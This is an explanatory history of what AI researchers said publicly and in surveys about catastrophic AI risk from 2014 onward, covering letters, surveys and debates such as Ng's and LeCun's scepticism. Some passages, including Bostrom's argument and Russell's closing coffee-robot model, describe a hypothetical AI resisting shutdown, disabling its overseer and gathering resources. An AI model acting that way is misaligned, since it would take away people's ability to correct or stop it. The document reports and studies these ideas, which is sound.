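# What AI researchers have said in public about catastrophic risk, 2014 to 2026

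## Terms, and how public and private views are measured

Since 2014, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have argued publicly about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, in open letters, interviews, papers, resignation posts and testimony. Thousands have also answered surveys whose organisers don't publish names. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their median answer was a 5% chance of human extinction or something about as bad, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median was also 5% in 2016, when the group first ran the survey, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Yet for years few researchers said anything similar under their own names, and people often assumed that nobody who worked in AI was worried.

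The median respondent put the risk at 5%, but 68% of respondents also thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, so the median is not a sign of panic. A researcher can hold both views and never state either in public because no journalist asks. The contrast between survey answers and public statements therefore does not yet show that anyone hid their views.

### What the risk terms mean

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control, by accident or through misuse. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that involves human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed fifty million people, that would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity could recover.

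People in the field use "p(doom)" as an informal name for a person's own estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. The number is less exact than it looks, because speakers may have different time periods in mind, such as this century or all of the future, and may make different assumptions about whether companies carry on as they are or governments step in. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, is carefully worded but still leaves some ambiguity. It uses the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so a respondent who answers 5% may put nearly all of it on disempowerment and almost none on extinction. AI Impacts acknowledges this and adds that some respondents' written comments mention risks other than extinction.

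### Who counts as an AI researcher

An AI researcher, in the broad sense, is someone who publishes AI research or does technical AI work at a company. Surveys define the group differently, though headlines tend to call all their respondents AI researchers. For ESPAI in 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in the previous year at one of five conferences or in one journal, and 2,778 replied. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) sampled more broadly for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveying people who had written papers in four AI-related categories of the preprint site arXiv. This included scientists who apply AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study AI. Of the 4,260 respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. The paper also describes a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial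 Intelligence, a scholarly society, and a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 "AI experts".

Two smaller groups, the technical staff of frontier companies and safety specialists, matter a good deal to the public record but make up little of such samples. Frontier companies are those that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Their technical staff may know systems that nobody outside has seen, and they depend on the company for their salaries. Safety specialists, whose job is to reduce the risks, are a minority among conference authors. Only 10.3% of ESPAI's 2023 respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, and AI Impacts treats that figure as a rough upper bound on the share of safety specialists in the sample. ESPAI's medians therefore mostly reflect the views of people who work on something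 else, unlike a letter from a company's safety team, whose members chose the subject because they thought it important.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A researcher's public position is what they say under their own name. Open letters are the easiest form of it to count and perhaps the easiest to misread, because signers endorse a text without saying how likely they think a catastrophe is. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could sincerely sign it, and so could someone who puts it at 60%. A signature does show that a named person, on a known date, was willing to let colleagues and employers see their name there. A missing signature shows much less. For example, the Future of Life Institute's letter of the same year asked for a pause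 in training the largest models, and a researcher could agree with everything it said about the danger but still think a pause was a bad remedy. A long list of names also doesn't show what share of the field agrees, unless the organisers count the people who read the letter and declined to sign.

Researchers can explain their reasons and conditions in an interview, which they can't do by signing a statement. But journalists usually interview people who are already well known, and they word the question differently each time. A p(doom) that a researcher gives on a podcast may be a considered estimate or just an answer given to move the conversation along.

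Resignation posts are useful evidence because someone who gives up a salary, and perhaps shares, over a safety concern probably means it. But people often leave for several reasons and choose which to mention, and colleagues who had the same worry but stayed don't write such posts. The person leaving may also have signed a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids a current or former employee to criticise the employer. Where such a clause applies, a warm farewell message is very weak evidence that the person left content.

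Anonymous surveys remove most of the risk of speaking candidly, and their organisers know how many people they invited. But ESPAI and similar surveys, as currently designed, cannot match answers to names, so nobody can compare a researcher's private figure with their public remarks. Any gap between the survey record and the public record can only be measured between groups. ESPAI respondents who said they had given the subject little or very little thought had the same median answer, 5%, as everyone else. AI Impacts rightly reads this as a sign that the headline figure does not come from committed worriers. It also means that some respondents may have had no view to conceal until they were asked.

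Some letters allow anonymous signatures, which puts them somewhere between an ordinary letter and a survey. The organisers can check that a signer works at a given company and then print only "current employee". Readers learn that at least a few insiders hold the view and expect trouble for saying so. But readers have to trust the organisers about who signed, cannot ask the anonymous signers follow-up questions, and do not learn how common the view is.

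### Who answers, and what they are answering

Non-response bias is the error that arises when the people who answer a survey differ in their views from those who do not. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 are very worried about AI. If 60 of the worried researchers and 90 of the other 800 reply, the response rate is 15%, and 40% of respondents are worried, compared with 20% of the field. If 30 of the worried researchers and 120 of the others replied instead, the response rate would still be 15%, but the survey would find the correct share of 20%. The response rate alone therefore does not show whether a survey is biased, though a low rate leaves more room for bias.

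ESPAI's response rate in 2023 was 15%. To avoid attracting mainly worried researchers, AI Impacts paid respondents and mentioned only "the future of AI progress" in its invitation. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few quit over the extinction questions. These are good precautions, but AI Impacts is reporting them in defense of its own survey. Comparisons of response rates also need care. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6% for their survey, which matches the number of people who started the questionnaire, while AI Impacts gives 4% for the same survey, which matches the number whose answers entered the final analysis.

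A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is worded or what options it offers. In ESPAI, Grace and colleagues gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the extinction question. One group was asked for the chance that AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment, and gave a median of 5%. Another was asked for the chance that this happens through human inability to control AI, and gave a median of 10%. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because losing control is only one way this could happen. No respondent saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves, but mentioning a concrete cause seems to have raised the estimates.

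Larger differences appear when surveyors ask for something other than a probability. If ten researchers each put the risk of extinction at 5% but worry most about misinformation, surveyors who ask for probabilities will accurately report a median of 5%. Surveyors who ask what one thing about AI most worries each researcher, as O'Donovan and colleagues did, will just as accurately report that none of the ten named extinction.

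### Four ideas from social science

The economist Timur Kuran gave the most direct account of a gap between private and public views in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definitions. A private preference is what a person would express without social pressure, a public preference is what the person conveys to others, and preference falsification is choosing a public preference that differs from the private one. In Kuran's opening example, as retold in a set of reading notes titled *Preference Falsification*, a man at his employer's dinner party dislikes the food and the décor, praises both, and is glad to leave.

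The guest meets a strict test by having one opinion and stating a different one. The Hindu uses the term more loosely, for people who keep some of their real thoughts to themselves, so silence counts too. The choice of definition matters a lot for AI researchers. A researcher who privately puts the risk of extinction at 5% misstates that view by telling a reporter that the whole worry is nonsense. If the same researcher just publishes papers on image recognition and never mentions extinction, that is silence, which counts only under the looser definition.

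Preference falsification is also hard to measure, since the usual method is to ask people in confidence whether they do it. Econlib reports interviews with 1,452 students at two American universities, 88% of whom said they had at some time pretended to hold more progressive views than they did. That figure includes anyone who had done so even once, and one reader of the post asked whether the students' answers might themselves be a case of preference falsification.

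Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what the other members believe. According to Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, the psychologist Floyd Allport described it in 1924, and he and his student Daniel Katz named it in 1931. In a familiar example, a lecturer invites questions, no one raises a hand, and each confused student concludes that all the others have understood. Katz found a more consequential case among white fraternity members, most of whom privately had no objection to admitting racial minorities but voted to keep them out because they believed most other members objected. Miller explains that in large groups, people infer the general opinion from the members they can see, and the most visible members are often untypical.

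To detect whether researchers misjudge their colleagues' views, a survey has to ask people both what they think and what they expect their colleagues to think. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked both questions in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of people in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that scaling up systems could solve real-world problems. This is good evidence that AI researchers can misjudge opinion in their own field, but it does not show that they misjudge opinion about catastrophic risk.

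The other two ideas do not depend on researchers hiding their opinions. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, noted that philosophers had failed to agree on what separates science from other activities, yet other people drew the line every day. Schools, for example, teach chemistry but not alchemy. He used "boundary-work" to mean scientists' efforts to draw that line in their own favour by publicly crediting science with qualities that rival activities supposedly lack. His main Victorian example is the physicist John Tyndall, who contrasted science with religion in some arguments and with practical engineering in others, at a time when British scientists had little money and few posts. Gieryn argues that boundary-work wins scientists authority and resources and protects their independence from politicians. A researcher who dismisses talk of extinction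 as science fiction may be doing boundary-work and still be sincere.

In *Inventing Accuracy*, a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1990) describes a "certainty trough" in how uncertainty about a technology varies with people's distance from its making. Uncertainty is high among the people who produce the knowledge, lower among those who rely on it but don't produce it, and rises again among people who are hostile to the technology or committed to a rival. The reading-group post *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007) gives Barry Goldwater, who ran for president in 1964, as an example of the last group. He preferred bombers and made the supposed inaccuracy of missiles a campaign issue.

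How sure an expert sounds depends on the audience as well as on how closely the expert was involved in the work. *Wrong, but Useful* (2013), by Christley, Mort and colleagues, gives examples from Britain's foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001. The government's chief scientific adviser told a parliamentary inquiry that modelling had projected what the outcome would be under each control strategy, while a scientific paper on the same model claimed only that it could help to explore the expected impact. But the modellers were sometimes less cautious. One paper reported that a model had in many cases predicted exactly which farms would become infected. A report to government completed the following year, with an author in common, called results for single farms too uncertain to be of much use.

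One objection to the trough, from the reading-group post, is that its horizontal axis combines distance with politics, which was the source of Goldwater's doubts. Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, found that producers and users are often hard to tell apart, and that modellers sometimes see the faults of their own models less clearly than some users do. O'Donovan and colleagues nonetheless say their survey supports the idea for AI, with more uncertainty among the researchers closest to the technology. The support is thin because they compared researchers' answers with polls of the British public, but had no data on the people one step removed, such as executives, investors and officials, as a group. Being unsure is also not the same as being worried, since a researcher who doubts that anyone can forecast AI may decline to give a number.

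## 2014 to 2016: the first warnings and the field's reply

Most of the people who first warned a wide public about AI had never built any. In 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published the bestseller *Superintelligence*. The title refers to a mind far more capable than people in almost every field. *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015), lays out his argument. An AI that could improve its own design might go quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, which is known as an intelligence explosion. It would still pursue whatever goal its makers had given it, and almost any goal, even winning a game, is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the machine off. The machine could therefore do people great harm without bearing them any ill will. Bostrom also suspected that learning to control such a machine would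 take longer than building it, so researchers could not safely put off the problem until the machine was nearly ready.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Late in 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", a line that The Stream's *The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence* quotes. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, then told Reddit users that he agreed with Musk and didn't understand why some people were not concerned, according to TechRadar's *Scared of robots*.

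None of the three was an AI researcher, but in May 2014 a prominent one, Stuart Russell, had joined Hawking and two other physicists in writing a newspaper article on the subject. Russell was a Berkeley professor and co-author of the field's standard textbook. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes the article's warning that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last.

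### The Puerto Rico meeting and the open letter

On 2 January 2015 about 70 researchers met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss AI safety. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new nonprofit whose founders included the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, hosted the meeting. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that FLI invited no reporters and would not release a full list of attendees because it wanted people to speak candidly. Tegmark told Khatchadourian that someone had suggested putting Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights.

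Six years earlier, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had convened a similar gathering, a panel on the long-term future of AI that met at Asilomar in California. Its members called for more technical work before anyone tried to judge the dangers, and thought near-term problems deserved more attention. Bart Selman of Cornell, who helped to organise it, recalled the mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". Between the two meetings, deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, broke records in recognising speech and images. Russell told Khatchadourian that nearly all the colleagues he spoke to had seen progress they did not expect. His account is some evidence that the technology had begun to change researchers' minds by 2015, though Russell was also trying hard to persuade them.

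The open letter that followed, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, has four paragraphs, and about half of the text describes progress in AI research. Its signers recommended more research on how to enjoy the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls". Its strongest statement is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not contain the words "risk", "danger" or "extinction". The signers did not ask anyone to slow down or submit to regulation, and they gave no estimate of how likely a disaster was. Only the longer research document that accompanied the letter discusses superintelligence, and its summary also opens with the "unprecedented benefits" that AI might bring.

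The letter's text was mild enough for FLI to collect signatures from almost every camp. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge counted over 70 in its *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated 11 January, and FLI now counts 11,251. The signatories included Russell, the AAAI's president Tom Dietterich, all three founders of DeepMind, and Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, the three best-known pioneers of deep learning. Two signatories, LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, were also among the most quoted sceptics about superintelligence. Both founders of the start-up Vicarious signed too. According to Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), a reporter asked one of them later that month how much effort the company put into guarding against superintelligence, and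 concluded from the reply that it was doing nothing. A signature therefore shows little more than that a researcher thought safety a respectable subject for research.

Some newspapers and broadcasters presented the letter as a call to protect humanity from machines. Selman, who had contributed to the text, told Popular Science that it was partly meant to calm such coverage, and that a takeover by superintelligent AI was "not that big of a worry for us". The headlines also alarmed Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders. Musk, who had backed the letter for reasons nearly opposite to Selman's, then gave FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. In the announcement, he talked about outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. The Popular Science writer, who had mocked other journalists for reading the letter as a warning of doom, then added a note admitting to having underplayed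 FLI's interest in superintelligence.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-remembered reply. In an early 2015 interview, published as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. A Mars colony might be crowded and polluted in hundreds of years, he said, but there was nothing useful to do about it now. Evil AI might likewise arrive in hundreds or thousands of years, and he did not know how to work on it productively.

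The joke contains a forecast and a claim about research, and Ng supported the forecast with an example from translation. Software had by then been trained on far more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet it still translated much worse than people did. He inferred that human learning must work very differently, and that human-level AI would need ideas nobody yet had. This was reasonable in 2015, but it could not show how long those ideas would take to find.

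Some of the worried writers disputed the claim about research while agreeing that AI was a long way off. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two of them wrote that they expected human-level AI later than AI scientists typically did. They wanted to start safety work anyway because they thought it would take several decades. They and Ng disagreed about whether early work would be useful, and could have done so even if they had agreed on a date. Ng also doubted that software would turn evil or become conscious, but Bostrom had not argued that it would. The machine Bostrom described does harm as a side effect of pursuing its goal and need not be conscious.

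In *Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, an answer first posted on Quora, Ng complained that fear of killer AI was already leading policy makers to spend resources on "a phantom" when they should have been thinking about lost jobs. Ng was milder at a conference in March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that Ng had no objection to other people forming committees to study the matter but did not want to sit on one.

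### LeCun's two arguments

LeCun also saw no emergency, but for different reasons. In February 2014, before Bostrom's book came out, LeCun told Piatetsky (2014), in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, that machines would eventually rival human intelligence, but rejected the "singularity", the idea that progress would then accelerate without limit. LeCun argued that growth that looks exponential may be the first half of an S-shaped curve, which flattens at some physical or economic limit. He compared research to driving fast in thick fog on what seems to be a highway but is really a parking lot with a brick wall at the end, and said enthusiasts for earlier methods had hit that wall several times. In a 2015 interview excerpted in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical*, LeCun blamed past collapses in support for AI on people who had promised things they couldn't deliver, which helps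 explain why talk of superhuman machines irritated researchers, whether it was hopeful or fearful.

The second argument was about engineering. In a Facebook post that Luke Muehlhauser, the director of a small AI safety institute, reproduced on his website, LeCun called an AI apocalypse extremely unlikely and at least a few decades away. LeCun said it would take many stupid mistakes at once, like building a car with no brakes and a thousand-horsepower engine that nobody could turn off. He marked the post as not really serious, but made the same case seriously in a question-and-answer session covered in City A.M.'s *Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity*. There he said that an existential threat was not impossible, but "we would have to be very stupid to let that happen".

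Faster progress would undermine Ng's argument that the danger is distant, but not LeCun's comparison with cars, which rests on confidence in the engineers. The comparison also responds to Bostrom more directly, but the analogy with brakes is its weak point. Carmakers know what brakes are for and can test them on a slow car first, and a car does not resist being stopped. Bostrom claimed that a sufficiently capable machine would have a reason to resist, whatever its goal, and LeCun assumed this was false without showing it.

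Etzioni did address that claim, arguing that a smart computer would not set its own goals because intelligence and autonomy are different things. But a machine can also do damage while pursuing a goal that people set for it, which was Bostrom's worry. Michael Littman of Brown University took a harder line than any of them. In January 2015 he called a world in which superintelligent machines enslave or destroy people "purely science fiction" (Polhemus, 2015, *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*). Part of his case was the mathematical argument that faster chips alone would not produce runaway intelligence, because no one knows a fast way to solve some of the problems that seem tied to human intelligence. He did worry about trading programs that crash the economy and control systems that black out cities.

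The field's closest thing to a collective reply came in September 2016 from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which plans to review the field every few years for a century. Its first panel, chaired by Peter Stone of the University of Texas, looked ahead to 2030 and found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. The panel also thought it unlikely that anyone would soon build machines with lasting goals of their own. Bostrom could have accepted both judgments, because he had written in *Superintelligence* that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close.

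### Researchers who shared the worry

Russell's main complaint was that AI researchers had assumed for fifty years that more intelligence is always better, and had not asked what would happen if they succeeded. Nuclear fusion researchers treat containment as part of their field, and he expected AI researchers to come to treat control the same way. Russell answered colleagues who thought success was centuries off with a story about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in the newspaper and thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day. The story shows that an eminent expert can be confident and wrong. Russell did not say that AI was close, and the story is not evidence that it was, since experts have also been right to dismiss many things.

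Others in the field had gone further, some of them years before Bostrom's book. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote in his doctoral thesis that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power. He later predicted that human-level AI would arrive in the mid-2020s and that serious risks would follow. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders made an AI ethics board a condition of the sale. David McAllester, a machine learning researcher in Chicago who had led the long-term group on the AAAI's panel, told Khatchadourian that he was uncomfortable claiming 99% certainty that people were safe for fifty years.

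Geoffrey Hinton was gloomier when Khatchadourian heard him talk with Bostrom at a Royal Society meeting in London in 2015. Hinton did not expect human-level AI before 2070, but he had little hope that it would do good because he thought governments would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". He also told Khatchadourian that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. A famous magazine quoted him by name eight years before he made the danger his main public subject, so his later warnings were not wholly new. In 2015, though, he thought there was plenty of time and did not campaign.

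### Two surveys and an argument about what they measured

Both sides also claimed the field's support. Müller and Bostrom had sent a short questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They told respondents to assume that such AI would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The last two columns of the table below give the average share each group put on the two bad outcomes.

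| Group | Answers / invited | Response rate | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 / 88 | 49% | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 / 111 | 65% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 / 250 | 10% | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 / 100 | 29% | 13% | 8% |
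| All | 170 / 549 | 31% | 13% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom led with the overall figure, about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. But two thirds of the answers came from two groups who had attended conferences that one or both of the surveyors organised. Many of those at the general intelligence conferences had come because they believed human-level AI was a sensible goal. The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors are better guides to the field. The Greek researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 6% and the most-cited authors put it at 8%, which is much lower but still substantial.

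These figures are also means, which a few extreme answers can raise. If two of the 29 most-cited authors who replied had answered 100% and the other 27 had answered 1%, the mean would still have been about 8%. The other 71 of the 100 invited did not reply. The invitation gave the full title of Bostrom's forthcoming book, including the word "Dangers", so recipients could guess what the surveyors were interested in. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to answer because he thought the whole exercise was biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied to do so. Three did, and they did not consistently expect human-level AI later than the others, but three people are too few to show whether those who didn't reply held different views.

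The question was not new. Müller and Bostrom mention a poll of 67 computer scientists that Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, published in 1973. Michie asked about the risk that machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered that question called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

Etzioni thought that Bostrom had polled the wrong people. In March 2016 the AAAI sent a single anonymous question on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers honoured for long and significant contributions to the field. They were given Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies (41%). None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and reported in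 MIT Technology Review that about 92% of the Fellows thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon, according to BioEdge's summary. His article's headline was that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied that Etzioni had asked experts about timing, not about a threat, and had inferred a lack of concern. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll and was still worried. Bostrom would have been another counterexample, since he thought the experts in his own survey tended to give dates that were too early. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They also argued that his results were consistent with Bostrom's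 survey, in which the median respondent gave even odds of human-level AI, a lower bar than superintelligence, only by 2040. They added that the headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

They were right that timing affects how urgent a problem is, and a Fellow who expected superintelligence in five hundred years had a decent reason to work on something else. But the answer "more than 25 years" covered both that Fellow and one who expected it in thirty years and was alarmed. Ng and Russell could both have chosen it. Only the 25% who answered "never" gave an answer that ruled out the danger Bostrom described.

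Dafoe and Russell's one figure about the threat itself was that more than half of the most-cited authors who answered Bostrom's survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or more. This makes it less likely that a few extreme answers produced the averages, but that majority was perhaps fifteen people, and "on balance bad" could mean something well short of catastrophe. Etzioni published a short response in which he defended the use of data and apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He did not answer the argument about timing.

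### How divided the field was

In May 2015 two bloggers collected quotations to show what AI researchers thought of the risks. Ramez Naam, a writer who had once managed AI researchers at Microsoft, published *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) on Marginal Revolution. He noted that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers and quoted four sceptics who were: Etzioni, Littman, LeCun and Ng. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied with a longer list in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, on his popular blog Slate Star Codex. It included Russell, McAllester, Legg and Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning, who had told FLI's conference that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries".

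Neither list can show what share of researchers held which view, because each compiler chose whom to include. Alexander included researchers who had made strong statements about either extreme risk or a singularity arriving soon. Some had made only the second kind, so not everyone on his list was worried. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, expected machines to replace humanity and looked forward to it. Alexander's list does show that Naam's four did not speak for everyone, and that reporters were wrong to write that genuine AI researchers weren't worried.

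Alexander also claimed that the two camps barely disagreed. By his account, both sceptics and believers said that a few bright people should start on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban research, and they differed only in which point they put first. Krakovna (2015) endorsed this reading for FLI in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*. Several of the sceptics fit it well. LeCun said that even an unlikely and distant risk called for thought, precautions and ethics panels like those that preceded genetic engineering. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom newspapers had presented as reassuring, thought that the stakes justified some effort even if the chance was small. Selman thought there was work for "a few people".

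Ng and Littman don't fit Alexander's account well. Someone who calls a danger a phantom and complains that it is diverting resources does not think more bright people should work on it. Alexander also conceded that researchers differed seriously over how soon to act, depending on whether they thought AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to respond. That is a large disagreement to set aside, because a handful of researchers may be enough if there will be years of warning, but far too few if there will be none. The agreement was real but limited, and much the same as the one that had let LeCun, Etzioni and Bostrom sign the same letter.

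Compilers could also quote only people who had spoken publicly. Russell wrote that senior researchers who had never expressed concern in public were telling him privately that the field should take the issue very seriously. He named none of them, and people who agreed with him may have been more likely to confide in him, so this is weak evidence of how many there were. But he was well placed to hear such views, and his is an early report that researchers were saying different things in private and in public. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, did write publicly, on his website, that he took the prospect of superhuman AI within twenty or thirty years very seriously. In the passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, he admitted that he risked "going out on a limb" among the serious scientists he hoped to count as his peers.

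## 2017 to 2022: the first large surveys and a quiet public record

In May and June 2016, Dafoe and four colleagues ran the first ESPAI, which asked several hundred researchers how good or bad advanced AI would be for humanity. Etzioni, whose headline appeared that September, left this question out.

### The 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of people who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 (21%) replied. The questions were about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This was a more demanding definition than Müller and Bostrom's.

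As in that earlier survey, respondents had to assume that such machines would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five outcomes. The surveyors asked, "How positive or negative do you expect the overall impact of this to be ..." The median answers were 20% for "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)", 25% for "on balance good", 20% for "more or less neutral", 10% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The medians don't add up to 100% because each was calculated separately.

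The 5% is conditional on such machines existing, so it is not quite a p(doom). Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that they would ever exist, and a 10% risk if they did, would have answered 10% but had a p(doom) of 5%. Extinction was also only an example of an extremely bad outcome, so some respondents may have had other disasters in mind.

Answers to other questions suggest that respondents did not have firm numbers in mind. Some were asked in how many years there would be an even chance that machines could do every task, and their median answer was 40. Others first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then estimated when all jobs would be automated. Their median answer was 90 years, although a machine that can do every task can do every job. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Katja Grace, who led the survey, conceded that the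 5% might be a "misuse of small probabilities". She still thought it notable when scientists gave such odds of disaster for a project they knew well.

The surveyors also showed some respondents a passage in which Russell made much the same argument as Bostrom about capable machines with badly chosen goals. Of those who answered, 70% called this at least a moderately important problem. But 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and about 8% thought it more valuable. The typical respondent thus agreed with Russell that the problem was real and with Ng that other work was more valuable at the time. A researcher with those views had little reason to raise the problem publicly, and would not have been hiding anything by staying quiet.

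Such a researcher might also have sounded reassuring to a reporter. Seventy-four respondents described what they saw as the main misunderstandings behind people's fears of AI. Thirteen said people underestimated how far off general AI was, and eleven named the idea that AI would control or fight us. Only two said people thought strong AI was further off than it was.

Grace wrote that from voiced opinion alone it was hard to tell whether concerned researchers were "a loud minority or the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg", and took the results as evidence that many others shared the concern without voicing it. That seems right about whether researchers thought the problem was real, but less so about whether they thought it was pressing. Researchers may also have misjudged one another's views. More than half thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when high-level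 machine intelligence would arrive, though AI Impacts found that forecasts varied a lot.

The sample leaned towards junior researchers. Respondents averaged about 2,700 citations and 8.6 years in the field, compared with 4,500 citations and 11.1 years for a random sample of non-respondents. Grace and colleagues called the differences small, but the people journalists quote tend to be senior and highly cited.

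According to AI Impacts, "When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?" was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. Much of that attention may have gone to jobs. The abstract gives forecast dates for AI to translate languages, drive trucks and perform surgery, but omits the median 5% probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

### The Asilomar Principles

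In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought more than 100 researchers and other thinkers to Asilomar. The institute had asked them beforehand how people should manage AI, and had turned their replies into a draft list of principles. At the meeting it kept only those on which 90% of the scientists agreed, according to New Atlas' *Move over Asimov*. The final list had 23 principles on research, ethics and longer-term issues.

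The principles were more explicit about catastrophic risk than the 2015 letter. One of them names "catastrophic or existential risks" and calls for planning in proportion to their expected impact. But a researcher who thought the expected impact was close to zero could also sign it, because it would then require almost no planning. Gizmodo presented the list as a way to avoid "apocalypse scenarios", while the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's summary stresses human values, ethical integrity and global cooperation.

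Early on, Gizmodo counted nearly 2,300 signers, of whom 880 were AI or robotics researchers. *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists later totals of 1,797 such researchers and 3,923 others, so fewer than a third of the signers worked in the field. Reporters again led with Hawking and Musk.

### The coffee robot

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in a Scientific American opinion piece, "Don't Fear the Terminator", that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. When LeCun posted the piece on Facebook, Russell, Bengio and others argued with him in the comments. A reader later copied out the exchange under the title *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Instrumental convergence is Bostrom's point that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on.

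Russell offered a toy model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human may switch the robot off first, with probability *p*, but the robot has a button that disables the human. Pressing the button raises the probability of delivering the coffee from 1 − *p* to 1, so the robot presses it however small *p* is, even though it has no hatred or built-in instinct to survive.

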